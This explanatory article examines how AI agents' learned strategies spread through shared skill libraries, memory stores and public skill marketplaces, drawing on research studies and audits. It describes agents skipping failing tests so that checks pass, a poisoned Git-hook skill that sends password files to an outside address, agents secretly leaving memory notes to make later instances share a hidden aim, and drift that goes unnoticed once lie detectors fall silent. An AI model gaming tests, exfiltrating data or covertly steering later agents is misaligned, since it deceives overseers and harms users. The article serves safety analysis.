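# How Strategies Learned by One AI Agent Spread Through Shared Skill Libraries and Memories

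## What skills, shared memories and instrumental strategies are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it edit files, use websites and act on other systems. Many agents save notes and procedures from the tasks they finish and read them again in later tasks, and some of these collections are shared by many agents and users. A method that one agent finds can then change what other agents do without anyone retraining their model.

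Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug and one automated test keeps failing. After several attempts, the agent adds a marker that makes the test program skip that test. The run now finishes without errors, the task counts as a success, and the agent saves the whole procedure to a collection that is open to other users. The procedure has a title such as "fixing a stuck build", and the skip marker appears between sensible steps about clearing caches and reinstalling packages. Some days later, an agent working for another user runs into a failing build, loads the procedure because the title fits, and also skips a test, perhaps one that would have caught a real fault.

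The case is imaginary, but the shortcut is familiar. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, lists adding skip markers as one way an agent can satisfy a test without debugging, along with weakening assertions and writing code that branches on the test's sample inputs.

### Agents, trajectories, skills and memory entries

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes the agent's loop as observation, reasoning, action and then a new observation. The full record of one task is called a trajectory, which *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) represents as an alternating sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ). *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026), a system that updates one skill collection for many users, keeps the user's prompt, the tool calls, the errors and the final answer. It keeps all of these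 because the final answer doesn't show the cause when a task fails because the agent left out a validation step or sent an argument in the wrong format.

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later. Researchers have applied the word to executable programs, lessons in ordinary language, packages of files, small add-ons to a model's weights and stored traces of past work. Packages matter most for sharing because people and programs can copy them from one machine to another. Zhou and colleagues define a packaged skill as a triple (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is a set of extra resources such as scripts and templates, and C is the set of conditions under which an agent should use the skill.

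Agent Skills' *What are skills* documents the common file format, in which a skill package is a folder with a text file named SKILL.md. When an agent starts, it loads only each skill's name and description, and it opens the instructions when a task fits the description. So in the imaginary case, the second agent picked the entry before reading the step with the skip marker.

A memory entry is a note, lesson or past example that is stored outside the model and that an agent reads in later sessions. *Using agent memory*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a system in which each session starts with no trace of earlier ones. A memory store, a collection of text documents shared across a workspace, appears to the agent as a folder that it can read and edit. The store typically holds user preferences, project conventions and past mistakes.

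A shared store is any skill library or memory that more than one agent or user reads from, even if it is disorganised or wasn't created for that purpose. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also counts codebases and a company's chat workspaces as long-term memory, because agents can write in them and other agents read them much later. It distinguishes this from working memory, which a narrow group of agents uses within a single task.

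### Five steps from one agent to the next

A strategy has to get through five steps to keep spreading. First, an agent, or a program that reads the agent's trajectory, writes the strategy down. Second, the people or software in charge of the store admit the new entry. Third, the entry is retrieved for a later task. Fourth, the agent on that task follows it. Fifth, that agent's work leads to another entry, or a new version of the old one, that still contains the strategy.

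Zhou and colleagues describe systems that pick out successful runs, compress them into short lessons and package the result as a skill. Each step can keep or drop a detail. The skip marker survives if the summary includes it as part of what made the task succeed. In experiments on coding agents, Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) found that much can be lost in writing. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted cheated more often on a new problem within the same conversation, but most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

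Checks on what enters a shared library or memory can be strict, lax or absent. Ma and colleagues run the old and new versions of a skill overnight on tasks from the day's work and keep whichever performs better. *SkillsVote* (2026) admits only successful procedures that other tasks can reuse. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces "dreaming", a scheduled review of past sessions. Customers can let it revise memory automatically or look at the changes first.

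A rule that relies on task success will admit the skip marker whenever the skipped test is part of the definition of success. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, argues more generally that one success is evidence that a procedure was useful once, but does not justify wider reuse.

A saved skill affects a later task only if the agent retrieves it and then follows it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures these two steps separately in a test environment where every task begins in a new container with a new conversation, and only the skill library carries over. Its main example is a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when a programmer records or sends a code change. A user asks an agent for a hook that sends local environment files, which often hold passwords, to a team address, and asks it to save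 this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, a user in a new session asks only for the standard hooks. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that posts the file to that outside address. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for turning experience into skills. After a series of malicious tasks, all 21 had written unsafe skills. In a later session of harmless tasks, 19 of them retrieved such a skill, and 15 did harm. In one combination, the agent had written broad unsafe skills but did not retrieve them for any task in the later session.

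Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from what they call activation authority, which is permission for the stored item to influence a later action. A system may, for example, keep a document for reference without allowing an agent to treat it as an instruction.

The harm that Mao and colleagues measured doesn't require the fifth step, rewriting, because one bad entry in a popular store can affect a thousand agents without being copied. Rewriting determines whether the strategy takes up a growing share of the store and whether it survives the removal of the entry that first held it. In Ma and colleagues' system, there is an opportunity for rewriting every day, because agents' sessions with the current skills become the evidence for the next night's updates. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, describes a similar loop as a seven-stage lifecycle in which execution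 feeds back into the discovery of new skills. Such a lifecycle follows one skill from formation to retirement, but a strategy can move between skills. Deleting the "stuck build" entry, for example, doesn't remove what other agents wrote after following it.

### Private and shared stores

A strategy can persist in a private store, which only one agent or user reads. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory that carried over between games and a hidden way to find the solution. Models often needed several games to discover the trick. Once a model had used it, it cheated at a much higher rate than the average over all games. This would be expected if the trick is hard to discover and memory preserves it. Another model with its own empty memory has to discover the trick itself.

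In the system of Ma and colleagues, a fix from one user's session can reach all the other users the next day, even though they never deal with one another. Public catalogues spread skills more widely. Zhou and colleagues list platforms that range from over 40,000 skills to over 700,000. These counts don't measure how many agents read each skill, and a large catalogue may well contain many that nobody opens.

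When more agents read a shared memory, they also apply it to more kinds of task. *The Verification Horizon* includes a case involving qutebrowser, an open-source web browser, in which an agent reasoned about a marker that skips certain tests on versions of an underlying library that lack a feature the tests need. Skipping tests for that reason can be legitimate. But if a summary shortens "skip this test on versions without the feature" to "skip the test", an agent on another project can't tell that the advice was conditional.

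Chen and colleagues show the same loss with a user who wants the fastest option even at a higher price. This preference is harmless as a note about that user, but if it is written into a general workflow in nearly the same words, it can influence purchases for people who never asked for it. Shao and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent reuses a tool outside the domain it was made for and exposes private data.

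Variety is also useful. Ma and colleagues point out that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a one-off fix. When many users run the same skill on different tasks, their successes and failures show where it works and where it breaks. This evidence helps most with procedures that fail visibly. A step that makes checks pass tends to look successful wherever agents use it, so more users may only improve its record unless someone inspects the work by other means.

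### Task methods, reward hacks and influence-seeking strategies

People build shared stores to spread useful ways of doing tasks. For example, an agent requesting data from a service might get several errors before working out that the service requires dates in a particular format. If it leaves a note in the store, the next agent can avoid those errors, which the user would welcome.

An instrumental strategy is a way of acting that helps with many different goals, such as passing a check, keeping access to a system or avoiding interruption. The most studied case is reward hacking, which Vaid defines as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the score itself is flawed, so an agent can do well by the rules while missing the purpose. Shao and colleagues give the example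 of a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds nobody requested because its memory links refunds with good ratings. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the setting lets the agent get around the task. The skip marker is an example, since the agent could change which tests ran.

An influence-seeking strategy aims to gain or keep power over people, resources or later agents. The Redwood essay imagines an AI that dislikes something about how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. The AI usually does nothing significant about it, but occasionally writes a prominent note in a memory bank that humans cannot read, so that later instances will care about it too. It keeps this secret because it expects the developer to object to the cost. Over many rounds, the concern could grow strong enough that the AI tries to take power over the developer, for example by tampering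 with the training data of future models. The essay calls this memetic spread, and its author described the risk at the time as speculative, with no clear concrete examples.

Evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others, because they would spread for different reasons. The date format and the skip marker both raise task scores, so a store that admits whatever raises scores will favour both. A note about AI welfare doesn't raise scores, so it needs an agent with a reason to write it, a route past admission, and later readers who are moved by it. A high rate of copied test cheats is therefore weak evidence of whether agents would take up such a note, and a store free of power-seeking notes may still be full of bad testing habits. Unsafe procedures that a malicious user plants, like the Git hook, spread through the same channel, so they are evidence of how the channel works but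 not of how often agents come up with harmful strategies on their own.

### The connection to scheming

An AI schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its overseers would reject. Developers test for scheming before they release a model, when the model has not yet read the memory entries that other agents will write during its deployment. The Redwood essay argues that a larger test probably would not solve this problem. Testers might be able to build an artificial memory bank of the right size, but they could not recreate the long history of writing and selection that shaped the real one. A model that seldom or never schemes in the tests could start scheming later, even though its weights have not changed.

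Vaid reaches a similar conclusion about reward hacking from experiments, and recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. A later essay, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, compared what AI companies had published about the risks of particular models. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment that spreads during deployment, but its overall assessment did not reflect that discussion.

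Shared skill libraries and memories give overseers something to inspect. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a disposition can pass between agents only through artifacts such as memory files, shared code repositories and public channels, which people may be able to monitor. This makes it easier to detect than a disposition encoded in a model's weights, provided that the entries are in readable text and somebody reads them. A memory bank that stores neural activations would be much harder to audit.

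## How shared skill libraries collect, screen and distribute what agents learn

Software can copy a lesson from one agent's session into other agents' instructions without anyone reading it first. SkillClaw, which Ma and colleagues built at Alibaba, automatically collects sessions, edits skills, tests the edits and distributes them.

### SkillClaw's daily cycle

During the day, each user works with their own agent, and SkillClaw uploads a record of every session. It logs which skills the agent consulted, whether any tool returned an error and roughly how well the session went. It then puts all sessions that used a skill s into a group, G(s), and sessions that used no skill into a separate group, G(∅). If a skill for reading spreadsheets worked for one user and failed for another, both records are in the same group, and comparing them may show what the skill lacks.

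A language model agent called the evolver reads each group and the current text of the skill. It can refine the skill, create a new one or make no change. It uses successful sessions to identify which parts to keep and failed ones to identify which to correct. It is instructed to prefer small edits to rewrites, and to work out whether the skill, the agent or the environment caused a failure before changing anything. A new skill should record facts that an agent could not guess, such as the address of a service or the format it requires. In G(∅), the evolver looks for procedures that agents had to work out for themselves and that are likely to be needed again.

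SkillClaw compares the old and new versions of a skill overnight in idle user environments, and a language model judges the results for task success and stable execution. If the new version does better, every agent receives it the next day. Otherwise, SkillClaw keeps the edit on file but doesn't use it. Ma and colleagues conclude that the library can't get worse over time, but that follows only if the comparison is reliable and covers everything users care about.

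To test the system, they simulated six days of use by eight users on WildClawBench, a set of 60 tasks in six categories that agents carry out in a full Linux environment. One model, Qwen3-Max, did the users' tasks, edited the skills and judged the edits. Ma and colleagues reported four of the six categories, and scores rose in all four between day 1 and day 6:

- social interaction, such as summarising Slack messages: 54.0% to 60.3%
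- search and retrieval: 22.7% to 34.6%
- creative work, such as making posters: 11.6% to 21.8%
- safety and alignment: 24.0% to 32.0%

The edits were mostly mundane. The only one that passed validation in social interaction turned a loose description of how to write a summary for executives into a strict order of steps. The only one in creative work added a check that the input files and folders were in place. Ma and colleagues also ran a smaller test with three requests of their own, in which one round of editing raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score on a request to save a report rose from 28.3% to 100% once a skill supplied details such as the output path. The score on a request that involved working out deadlines rose only 6.9 points, so missing facts seem easier to share than better reasoning.

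Some of the main gains may be noise. The search score rose from 30.0% to 34.6% on day 4, but the log for the night before lists no new skill text. The validator had rerun the same library and got a higher score. The safety score rose on day 5 after a similar retest. The experiment also compared later days with day 1, not with a control group of users who kept the original skills for all six days.

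One case study shows how a helpful edit to a skill could also help agents cheat. An agent had to write an object-detection script for a code library without documentation. The edited skill told agents to look through nearby files when an expected path was missing, and Ma and colleagues credit it with leading the agent to some packaged inputs and a file called gt_boxes.json. In object detection, "gt" usually stands for ground truth, the correct answers. Ma and colleagues present the find as an example of more robust execution, and it is unclear whether the agent used what was in the file. Searching nearby files is sensible when a workspace is incomplete, but the same advice would lead agents to the answers on any task where someone had left them in those files.

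### Crediting the right cause

An agent can succeed at a task for reasons unrelated to the skill it was given. For example, it may have ignored the skill and found its own way. To account for this, *SkillsVote* divides each trajectory into subtasks, each with one objective, one main source of evidence about the outcome and at most one attached skill.

For each subtask, the system records whether the environment confirmed the result, a person would have to judge it, or there was no clear signal. It also records what caused the outcome and what the agent discovered that was missing from the skill. Only a subtask that succeeded and produced a reusable discovery can change the library. The system merges discoveries that support the same change, then either makes the smallest edit the evidence justifies or creates a new skill. It discards ordinary trial and error and constants specific to a single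 task.

These rules would remove many false lessons, but they might let through the skip marker from the imaginary stuck build. The build finished, the agent found the method through its own exploration, and the method works on other projects. The rule against task-specific constants keeps out copied answers, but a skip marker is a general way of passing a check. *SkillsVote* recognizes that the evaluation signal itself may explain an outcome, so careful attribution could catch this case. Its main results measure task scores, which don't show how often that happens.

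The experiments used two sets of coding tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 89 command-line tasks and SWE-Bench Pro with 731 software engineering tasks. Three OpenAI models worked through each set, starting with an empty library. Scores rose in all six combinations of model and task set, by between 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which turned finished trajectories into skills without identifying what had caused the success, raised the score in three combinations and lowered it in the other three. On Terminal-Bench, a library built in advance from a related set of command-line tasks helped more, adding 7.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.8 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only 1.4 for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three.

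Retrieval mattered as well as admission, since a skill that passes admission may still help or hurt depending on how the library matches it to tasks. On the hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, when agents could see the whole growing library, gains on some tasks raised the average score by 3.3 points, but losses on others lowered it by 6.7. When a separate agent instead searched the library before each task and passed on a few relevant skills with a short guide, gains and losses were equal, at 6.0 points each.

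### Sharing the raw record

Agents can also share their work without anyone summarising it. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), Kim, He and colleagues built a store of short pieces of trajectories that many different models contribute to and read from. The name comes from research on how groups of people divide up knowledge and find out who knows what.

Each piece has a key, which the system uses for searching, and a value, which the reader receives. Write x for the task description, oₜ for what the agent observes at step t, and τₜ for the whole step, meaning the observation and the action that followed. Then

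key = f(x, τₜ₋₅, …, τₜ₋₁, oₜ)  and  value = (τₜ, …, τₜ₊₄),

where f turns text into a list of numbers so that similar situations get similar numbers. An agent in the middle of a new task searches with its own recent steps and gets the next five steps that another agent took from a similar position.

Only pieces of successful trajectories enter the store. In one version of the system, a ranking model chooses among the 20 closest matches. Kim and colleagues trained it by having an agent attempt a task with and without a piece and recording the difference in score, so the ranking favours pieces that raised scores in the past. The ranking can also use the contributing model's results on public benchmarks.

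Across the 34 models that read from the store, average success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, rose from 47% to 55%, and to 64% with the best ranking model. On WebArena, where agents use websites, average success rose from 18% to 20%, about two more tasks out of 88, and ranking did not raise it further. The reading models benefited from contributions by both stronger and weaker models.

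Methods also moved between kinds of task. When Kim and colleagues let agents retrieve only pieces from other types of household task, agents still succeeded 60% of the time. The amount a model contributed was a poor guide to its influence. Three contributors supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld entries, but the other 31 supplied 31.8% of what agents retrieved. Checking only a store's most common entries could therefore miss a method that few agents contributed but many read. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no defence against contributors who deliberately add harmful trajectories.

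### Whether agent-written skills help at all

The scores so far come from the teams that built the systems. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general evaluation, with 87 tasks from eight fields. Automated tests determine whether an agent has succeeded. Agents attempted each task with and without curated skills, which came from public repositories or from contributors' own expertise. Across 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that runs the model as an agent), curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. It was largest in natural science and smallest in mathematics and software engineering, where models probably know more of the procedures already.

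In three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had the agent write its own skills and then use them to solve the task. Pass rates were lower than for agents with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* summarises, the average loss was only 1.3 points. People often cite that result as evidence that model-written skills bring no consistent benefit. When Li and colleagues read the trajectories, they found that some agents never opened the skills they had written. Others used up effort on writing skills and had too little left for the task, or followed advice that was confidently stated but wrong.

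The negative result comes from a test of a model writing skills from its existing knowledge. It doesn't directly apply to SkillClaw and *SkillsVote*, which start from a record of what worked and what failed. *Skill∞* (2026) supports this distinction. It describes an agent that revises skills over repeated trials and accepts a fix only when a new run makes progress on the failure it was meant to address. The pass rate on SkillsBench with these skills was 60.7%, higher than with human-curated skills in the same comparison. It was 55.9% before the agent improved its own revision procedure.

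Agent-written skills therefore seem to become useful when the agent can see which version a checker scored higher. The same feedback can also lead the agent to fit a skill to what the checker rewards. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found a mild form of this even among human-curated skills. They compared the instructions, skills and grading code for SkillsBench and reanalysed 7,554 of its public runs. In three tasks, the skill contained something that was needed to pass the grader but missing from the instructions. One of these tasks asked for a distance related to an earthquake. The grader accepted only answers within 0.01 km of a value calculated with a particular map projection, which was named only in the skill.

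On those three tasks, the average score rose from 5.0% without skills to 79.6% with them. Excluding these tasks lowers the average gain in Zhang and Long's data from 18.7 points to 16.1, so most of the benefit of curated skills comes from elsewhere. Zhang and Long don't suggest that anyone wrote the skills to suit the grader. One of the three skills told agents to recalculate a spreadsheet before saving it, which is good practice anyway. But the owner of a library can't tell from a higher score whether a skill taught agents to do the work or told them how it would be graded.

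Zhang and Long also show that selecting skills by score can mislead. They tried a rule that loaded skills only where agents had done badly without them, and in the logs it seemed to gain 2 to 3 points. When they shuffled the labels that marked which runs had used skills, so that skills could have no effect, the rule still seemed to gain 4 to 7 points, because the same noisy scores were used to choose the cases and to measure the result. On runs that the rule had not used, there was no significant gain. SkillClaw keeps whichever version scored higher, so it is open to the same error, which would help explain the improvements that followed a retest of an unchanged library.

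SkillsBench reported that curated skills lowered scores on some tasks. In their reanalysis, Zhang and Long found a statistically significant gain on 26 tasks and a significant loss on none, but with at most three runs per condition, they could easily have missed a real loss.

### Company folders, team memory and public catalogues

Outside research systems, the simplest way to share skills inside a company is to keep them with the code. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a proposal from Mozilla.ai, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, loads skills from a folder inside a project. If a team keeps the project in a shared repository, everyone's agent gets the same skills. Code reviewers can also review changes to the skills, although they may read written advice less closely than code. Plugins, which bundle skills with other settings, let people install the whole bundle with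 one command.

Team memory, such as Anthropic's shared memory stores, needs no installation. An edit to a stored document can affect the next session that opens it.

In public marketplaces, users usually have to choose and install skills themselves. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) covers three of these marketplaces. On 9 March 2026, ClawHub offered 18,412 skills, SkillsDirectory 36,109 and Skills.sh 86,800. ClawHub reviews and hosts the skills that people upload. Skills.sh is closer to an index of other people's repositories, and it lists a skill once someone has installed it using the marketplace's command-line tool with usage reporting on.

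Mozilla.ai's proposed commons, called cq, would add a public memory for lessons too small to be skills. Wilson labels his March 2026 draft exploratory. A typical entry would warn that a payment service reports a certain error in an unusual way. Software would first check the entry for harmful content and personal data, and the agent would then save it in a local store. A person would have to approve the entry before it moved to a store for the whole organisation, and it would need another review before it reached the public store. Other agents could then confirm that the entry had solved their problem. Confirmations from many separate organisations would count for more than the same number from a few.

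The stores differ in what an entry needs in order to get in, and in what then brings it to an agent's attention.

| Store | What gets an entry in | What brings it to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| SkillClaw | Better results than the old version on the day's tasks, as judged by a model | The agent's choice from a list of skills |
| SkillsVote | A successful subtask with a reusable discovery | A separate agent's search before the task |
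| Multi-Agent Transactive Memory | Full success on the task | Similarity to the current situation, then predicted gain in score |
| ClawHub | Review and security scans | Installation by a user |
| SkillsDirectory | Moderation and rule-based security scans | Installation by a user |
| Skills.sh | A first installation by any user | Installation by a user, with a public ranking based on usage |
| cq (proposed) | Automatic safety and privacy checks for the local store, human approval as well for the others | Relevance, with a confidence score based on confirmations |

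Confirmations and download counts add people's or agents' judgement to the automatic tests, but that judgement may rest on the same evidence as the tests. A user whose build finishes is likely to be satisfied with the skill that finished it. An agent that confirms a cq entry reports that its problem went away, which would also happen if the entry told it to skip the failing test. A human reviewer who understands what that step does could reject such an entry.

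cq's design would affect which entries agents read. The plugin Wilson describes searches the commons automatically when an agent runs into an error, so agents would see entries about getting past errors while they are stuck. A good workaround saves the most time at that point, but a shortcut is also most tempting then.

Entries would also lose detail before publication, because agents would remove information about the company. In one of Wilson's examples, a company's agents learn that one internal service needs a timeout of 15 seconds, not the documented 5. The public version advises that internal services running batch operations may need three times their documented timeout. It tells readers to check, but it generalizes from a single service.

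### Pinned versions, automatic updates and recall

How fast an edit spreads depends on whether agents read a fixed copy or the latest one. A pinned skill stays at the version the user installed until someone changes it. With automatic updates, the agent gets the store's current version.

SkillClaw updates automatically, and the overnight test is the only delay. If a bad edit passes the test, it reaches all users on the same day. A correction could reach them just as fast if somebody notices the fault and still has the earlier text. SkillClaw's workspace includes a folder for previous versions of each skill and the evidence behind each change, but only one of the system's modes keeps the folder between rounds of editing.

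The Skills.sh tool downloads each skill from GitHub rather than from a copy kept by Skills.sh, so two people who install the same listing a month apart may get different instructions. The repository's owner can change the text, and sometimes a stranger can too. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could have registered again. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names to protect users and told the marketplaces.

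ClawHub distributes its own copy of each skill, so changes on GitHub don't affect it. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend this model, along with snapshots that can't be altered. Snapshots make it possible to establish exactly which text an agent followed. But each correction becomes a new snapshot, and people who installed the old one won't receive it unless they or their software request it.

Deleting a skill at its source also prevents new downloads but doesn't remove the copies already on people's machines, because a skill is a folder of files. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills in the marketplaces' indexes no longer existed in the repositories they pointed to.

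A skill's behavior can change even when its text is pinned, because a script inside it may download the newest version of other software each time it runs. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security audit of public marketplaces, classifies such unpinned dependencies as a low-severity weakness.

Wilson proposes that entries in cq expire gradually. An entry's confidence would start to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation, and a newer entry could explicitly replace it. This would clear out advice about old software that nobody uses any more. It would do little against a bad habit that remains popular, because each agent that found it useful could renew it. If the public store withdrew an entry, the organisations that contributed to it would get a notice and decide whether to change their own copies.

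### What audits of public marketplaces measure

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their scanner combined fixed rules with language model classifiers and flagged 26.1% of the skills for at least one vulnerability. The most common kinds were ways of sending data to outsiders, in 13.3% of skills, and ways of gaining more access than the skill's purpose required, in 11.8%. On skills the researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

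The 26.1% covers skills with deliberate malice, careless code or patterns that could enable harm, such as very broad access to files. Liu and colleagues call all of these "vulnerabilities" because their scanner can't reliably tell them apart. They put the share of skills with severe patterns that strongly suggest malice at 5.2%. The scanner also flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, in part because tools that test defences have to do many of the things an attacker does.

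Holzbauer and colleagues later examined 238,180 different skills and found that scanners often disagree. Five scanners had all checked 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

The researchers then took skills that two scanners had both rated a serious risk and examined the GitHub projects around them. A skill that reads passwords may look alarming by itself but be ordinary in a project that manages cloud accounts. Of the 2,887 skills examined this way, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

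That figure casts more doubt on the alarm about malicious skills than on the 26.1%, because the two audits used different samples and careless code is still a weakness even when it fits the project around it. The check also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project to compare them with, and read only a few files from each repository. Two reviewers confirmed by hand that 18 repositories looked harmless, but Holzbauer and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could build a respectable project around a harmful skill.

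Both audits looked for defects and malice, not for strategies that agents learn by trying to finish tasks. The skill for fixing a stuck build would probably pass both, because it sends no data out, needs no extra permissions and suits a software project. An audit for learned shortcuts would have to check how following a skill affects the work, for instance by running the tests that this skill tells agents to skip.

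It would also help to know how many public skills were written by agents, but the main figures in both audits combine skills written by people with skills written by agents. The account that published a skill doesn't show who wrote it, since a person can publish a skill that an agent wrote.

Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved 296,389 skills from their four sources, and about a fifth were duplicates that appeared in more than one source. Liu and colleagues found even more repetition among scripts. Of 54,980 scripts, they removed 34,956 as copies of scripts that appeared in several skills. Both teams identified duplicates at least partly by comparing content, so an agent's rewritten version of an existing skill could count as new. These marketplaces may therefore contain more copied strategies than copied text.

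Installations seem to be concentrated in a small number of skills. Of 62,219 scanned skills on Skills.sh, 755 (about 1.2%) had more than 1,000 installations. Wilson's draft put the most popular skill at over 26,000. Among these popular skills, 16.2% were flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 19.3% of all skills, so popularity was only a weak sign of quality by the scanners' standards. An edit to one of them could reach many more agents than an edit to a typical skill, although installing a skill doesn't mean an agent ever opened it.

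## The argument that sharing favours strategies that seek influence

An entry usually gets into a shared store because it helped with a task, but an influence-seeking strategy could get in because the agent that holds it wants later agents to hold it too. In its 2025 essay on memetic spread, Redwood Research uses this difference to argue that long-term aims are especially likely to pass from one agent to another.

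This worry predates today's skill libraries. In the comments on a forum post, *What if memes are common in highly capable minds*, Daniel Kokotajlo described AIs that are few at first, hold mostly ordinary human ideas and seem aligned even to themselves. He worried about what might happen once there were many more of them, perhaps smarter ones. Another commenter thought that a large population of similar AIs might circulate ideas that are unlike human ones and harder for people to predict.

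### From one agent's aim to many

The Redwood essay supplies a mechanism, and its argument has three explicit premises:

1. Some instances of a model (separate running copies of it) sometimes hold a long-term aim that the developer would reject.
2. Such an aim gives an instance a reason to make later instances share it.
3. Long-term memory gives it the means.

The conclusion is that long-term aims will be more common among the things instances pass on than they are among the instances themselves.

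The essay's example of an AI that cares about AI welfare shows why. The AI usually acts on this concern in small ways that leave nothing for later instances to read, such as replacing some padding tokens (filler that software adds while a model runs) with more pleasant ones. Later instances see only the occasional note it leaves in the memory bank, so they inherit the most forward-looking part of its behaviour. According to the essay, the AI's motives may be justifiable in this case.

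Suppose, for illustration, that an agent holds a long-term aim in 10 of 10,000 sessions, and that in half of those it leaves a note to win over later agents. In 1% of the other sessions, the agent leaves a note about its values without trying to influence later agents. The store then contains about 105 notes about values. Five of them, nearly 5%, promote the long-term aim, which the agent held in only 0.1% of sessions.

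But an aim can be over-represented in the store and still die out. If only three agents in the next 10,000 sessions adopt the aim from those five notes, it is rarer than before. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, which the essay leaves implicit, that enough of the agents that read such a note adopt its aim.

### Deliberate transmission and selection without intent

Deliberate transmission requires all four premises to hold, and the note must also get past any checks on the store. The Redwood essay calls this form more insidious because the agents would try to get around countermeasures. Companies would probably notice agents that misused memory by accident, since the results would look bad under ordinary oversight.

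Selection can occur without any agent holding a long-term aim or caring what later agents do. It requires only that entries differ, that some rule keeps certain entries and drops others, and that agents act on what they read. The skip marker in the stuck-build skill spreads this way. It stays in the library because builds finish when agents use it, whatever the agent that wrote it wanted.

Safety checks, as well as test scores, can determine which strategies are kept. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, a fictional scenario on Redwood Research's blog, describes a model named Agent-0 whose preferences change as its memories grow longer. The developers see their lie detectors fire and adjust the training until the detectors stop. Agents whose drift is detected are corrected again and the rest are left alone, so agents that drift undetectably accumulate over time. This result depends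 on the developers treating a silent detector as proof that the drift is gone. A developer who found out why the memories caused the drift could avoid it.

Agents may also pick up a tendency without any selection. In its 2026 post on risk reports, Redwood Research suggests that an agent working in a shared codebase might continue a bad habit it sees in the existing code, without planning to spread anything. Redwood compares this to subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

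The strategies favoured by selection without intent depend on the store's rule for what to keep. A store that keeps whatever raises task scores will favour influence-seeking only if influence helps with the tasks it measures. For example, an agent that keeps an access token after finishing a task can start the next one without waiting for a person's approval. If the store records faster completion, "keep the token" becomes standard advice, although no agent wanted lasting access for its own sake.

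Another post from Redwood Research describes the behavioural selection model, a general way to think about such cases. The post diagrams the causes and consequences of a "cognitive pattern" being selected, meaning that it has influence during deployment. In the post's simplified example, a coding agent's training reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second model that rates its work. To apply the diagram to a shared store, one would replace the reward with admission, retrieval and reuse, and ask which patterns of behaviour lead to each.

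The two routes can also combine. An agent with a long-term aim could write a skill that helps with spreadsheets and add a paragraph promoting the aim. The library would admit the skill because it helps with spreadsheets, and the paragraph would enter with it.

### Why tests before release could miss it

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that government institutes test a fixed version of a model for dangerous capabilities. The results stay valid until the developer releases an update, and then the institute tests again. A system whose agents write to a shared store every day has no clear point at which the old results expire and new tests are due.

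This is worse when long-term aims are rare. Suppose an agent forms one once in 100,000 sessions. A developer that runs 10,000 test sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. Ten million sessions of real use would produce about a hundred cases, and any of them could leave a note.

The tests may also be the wrong setting for revealing influence-seeking strategies. Redwood's 2026 post suggests that an AI might consider ambitious strategies only when it has an ambitious real-world task, with more computing power within reach and more people to influence. Testers can describe such a situation to a model, but it is hard to put the model in a real one.

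A model whose bad aims arise only after testing can pass these tests without any deception. Deceptive alignment, the more familiar worry, involves a model that already has bad aims during testing and must hide them reliably until after release. Redwood Research concludes that the spread of bad aims during deployment could become a danger in less capable models than deceptive alignment would require.

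Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* separates AIs that scheme during training from AIs that behave like schemers in deployment. It tentatively guesses that about half of the AIs that behave like schemers in deployment will not have schemed in training. The guess is about more capable future systems and is not based on measurements, but if it is even roughly right, much of the risk would remain even when an AI had not schemed in training.

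### What risk reports would have to cover

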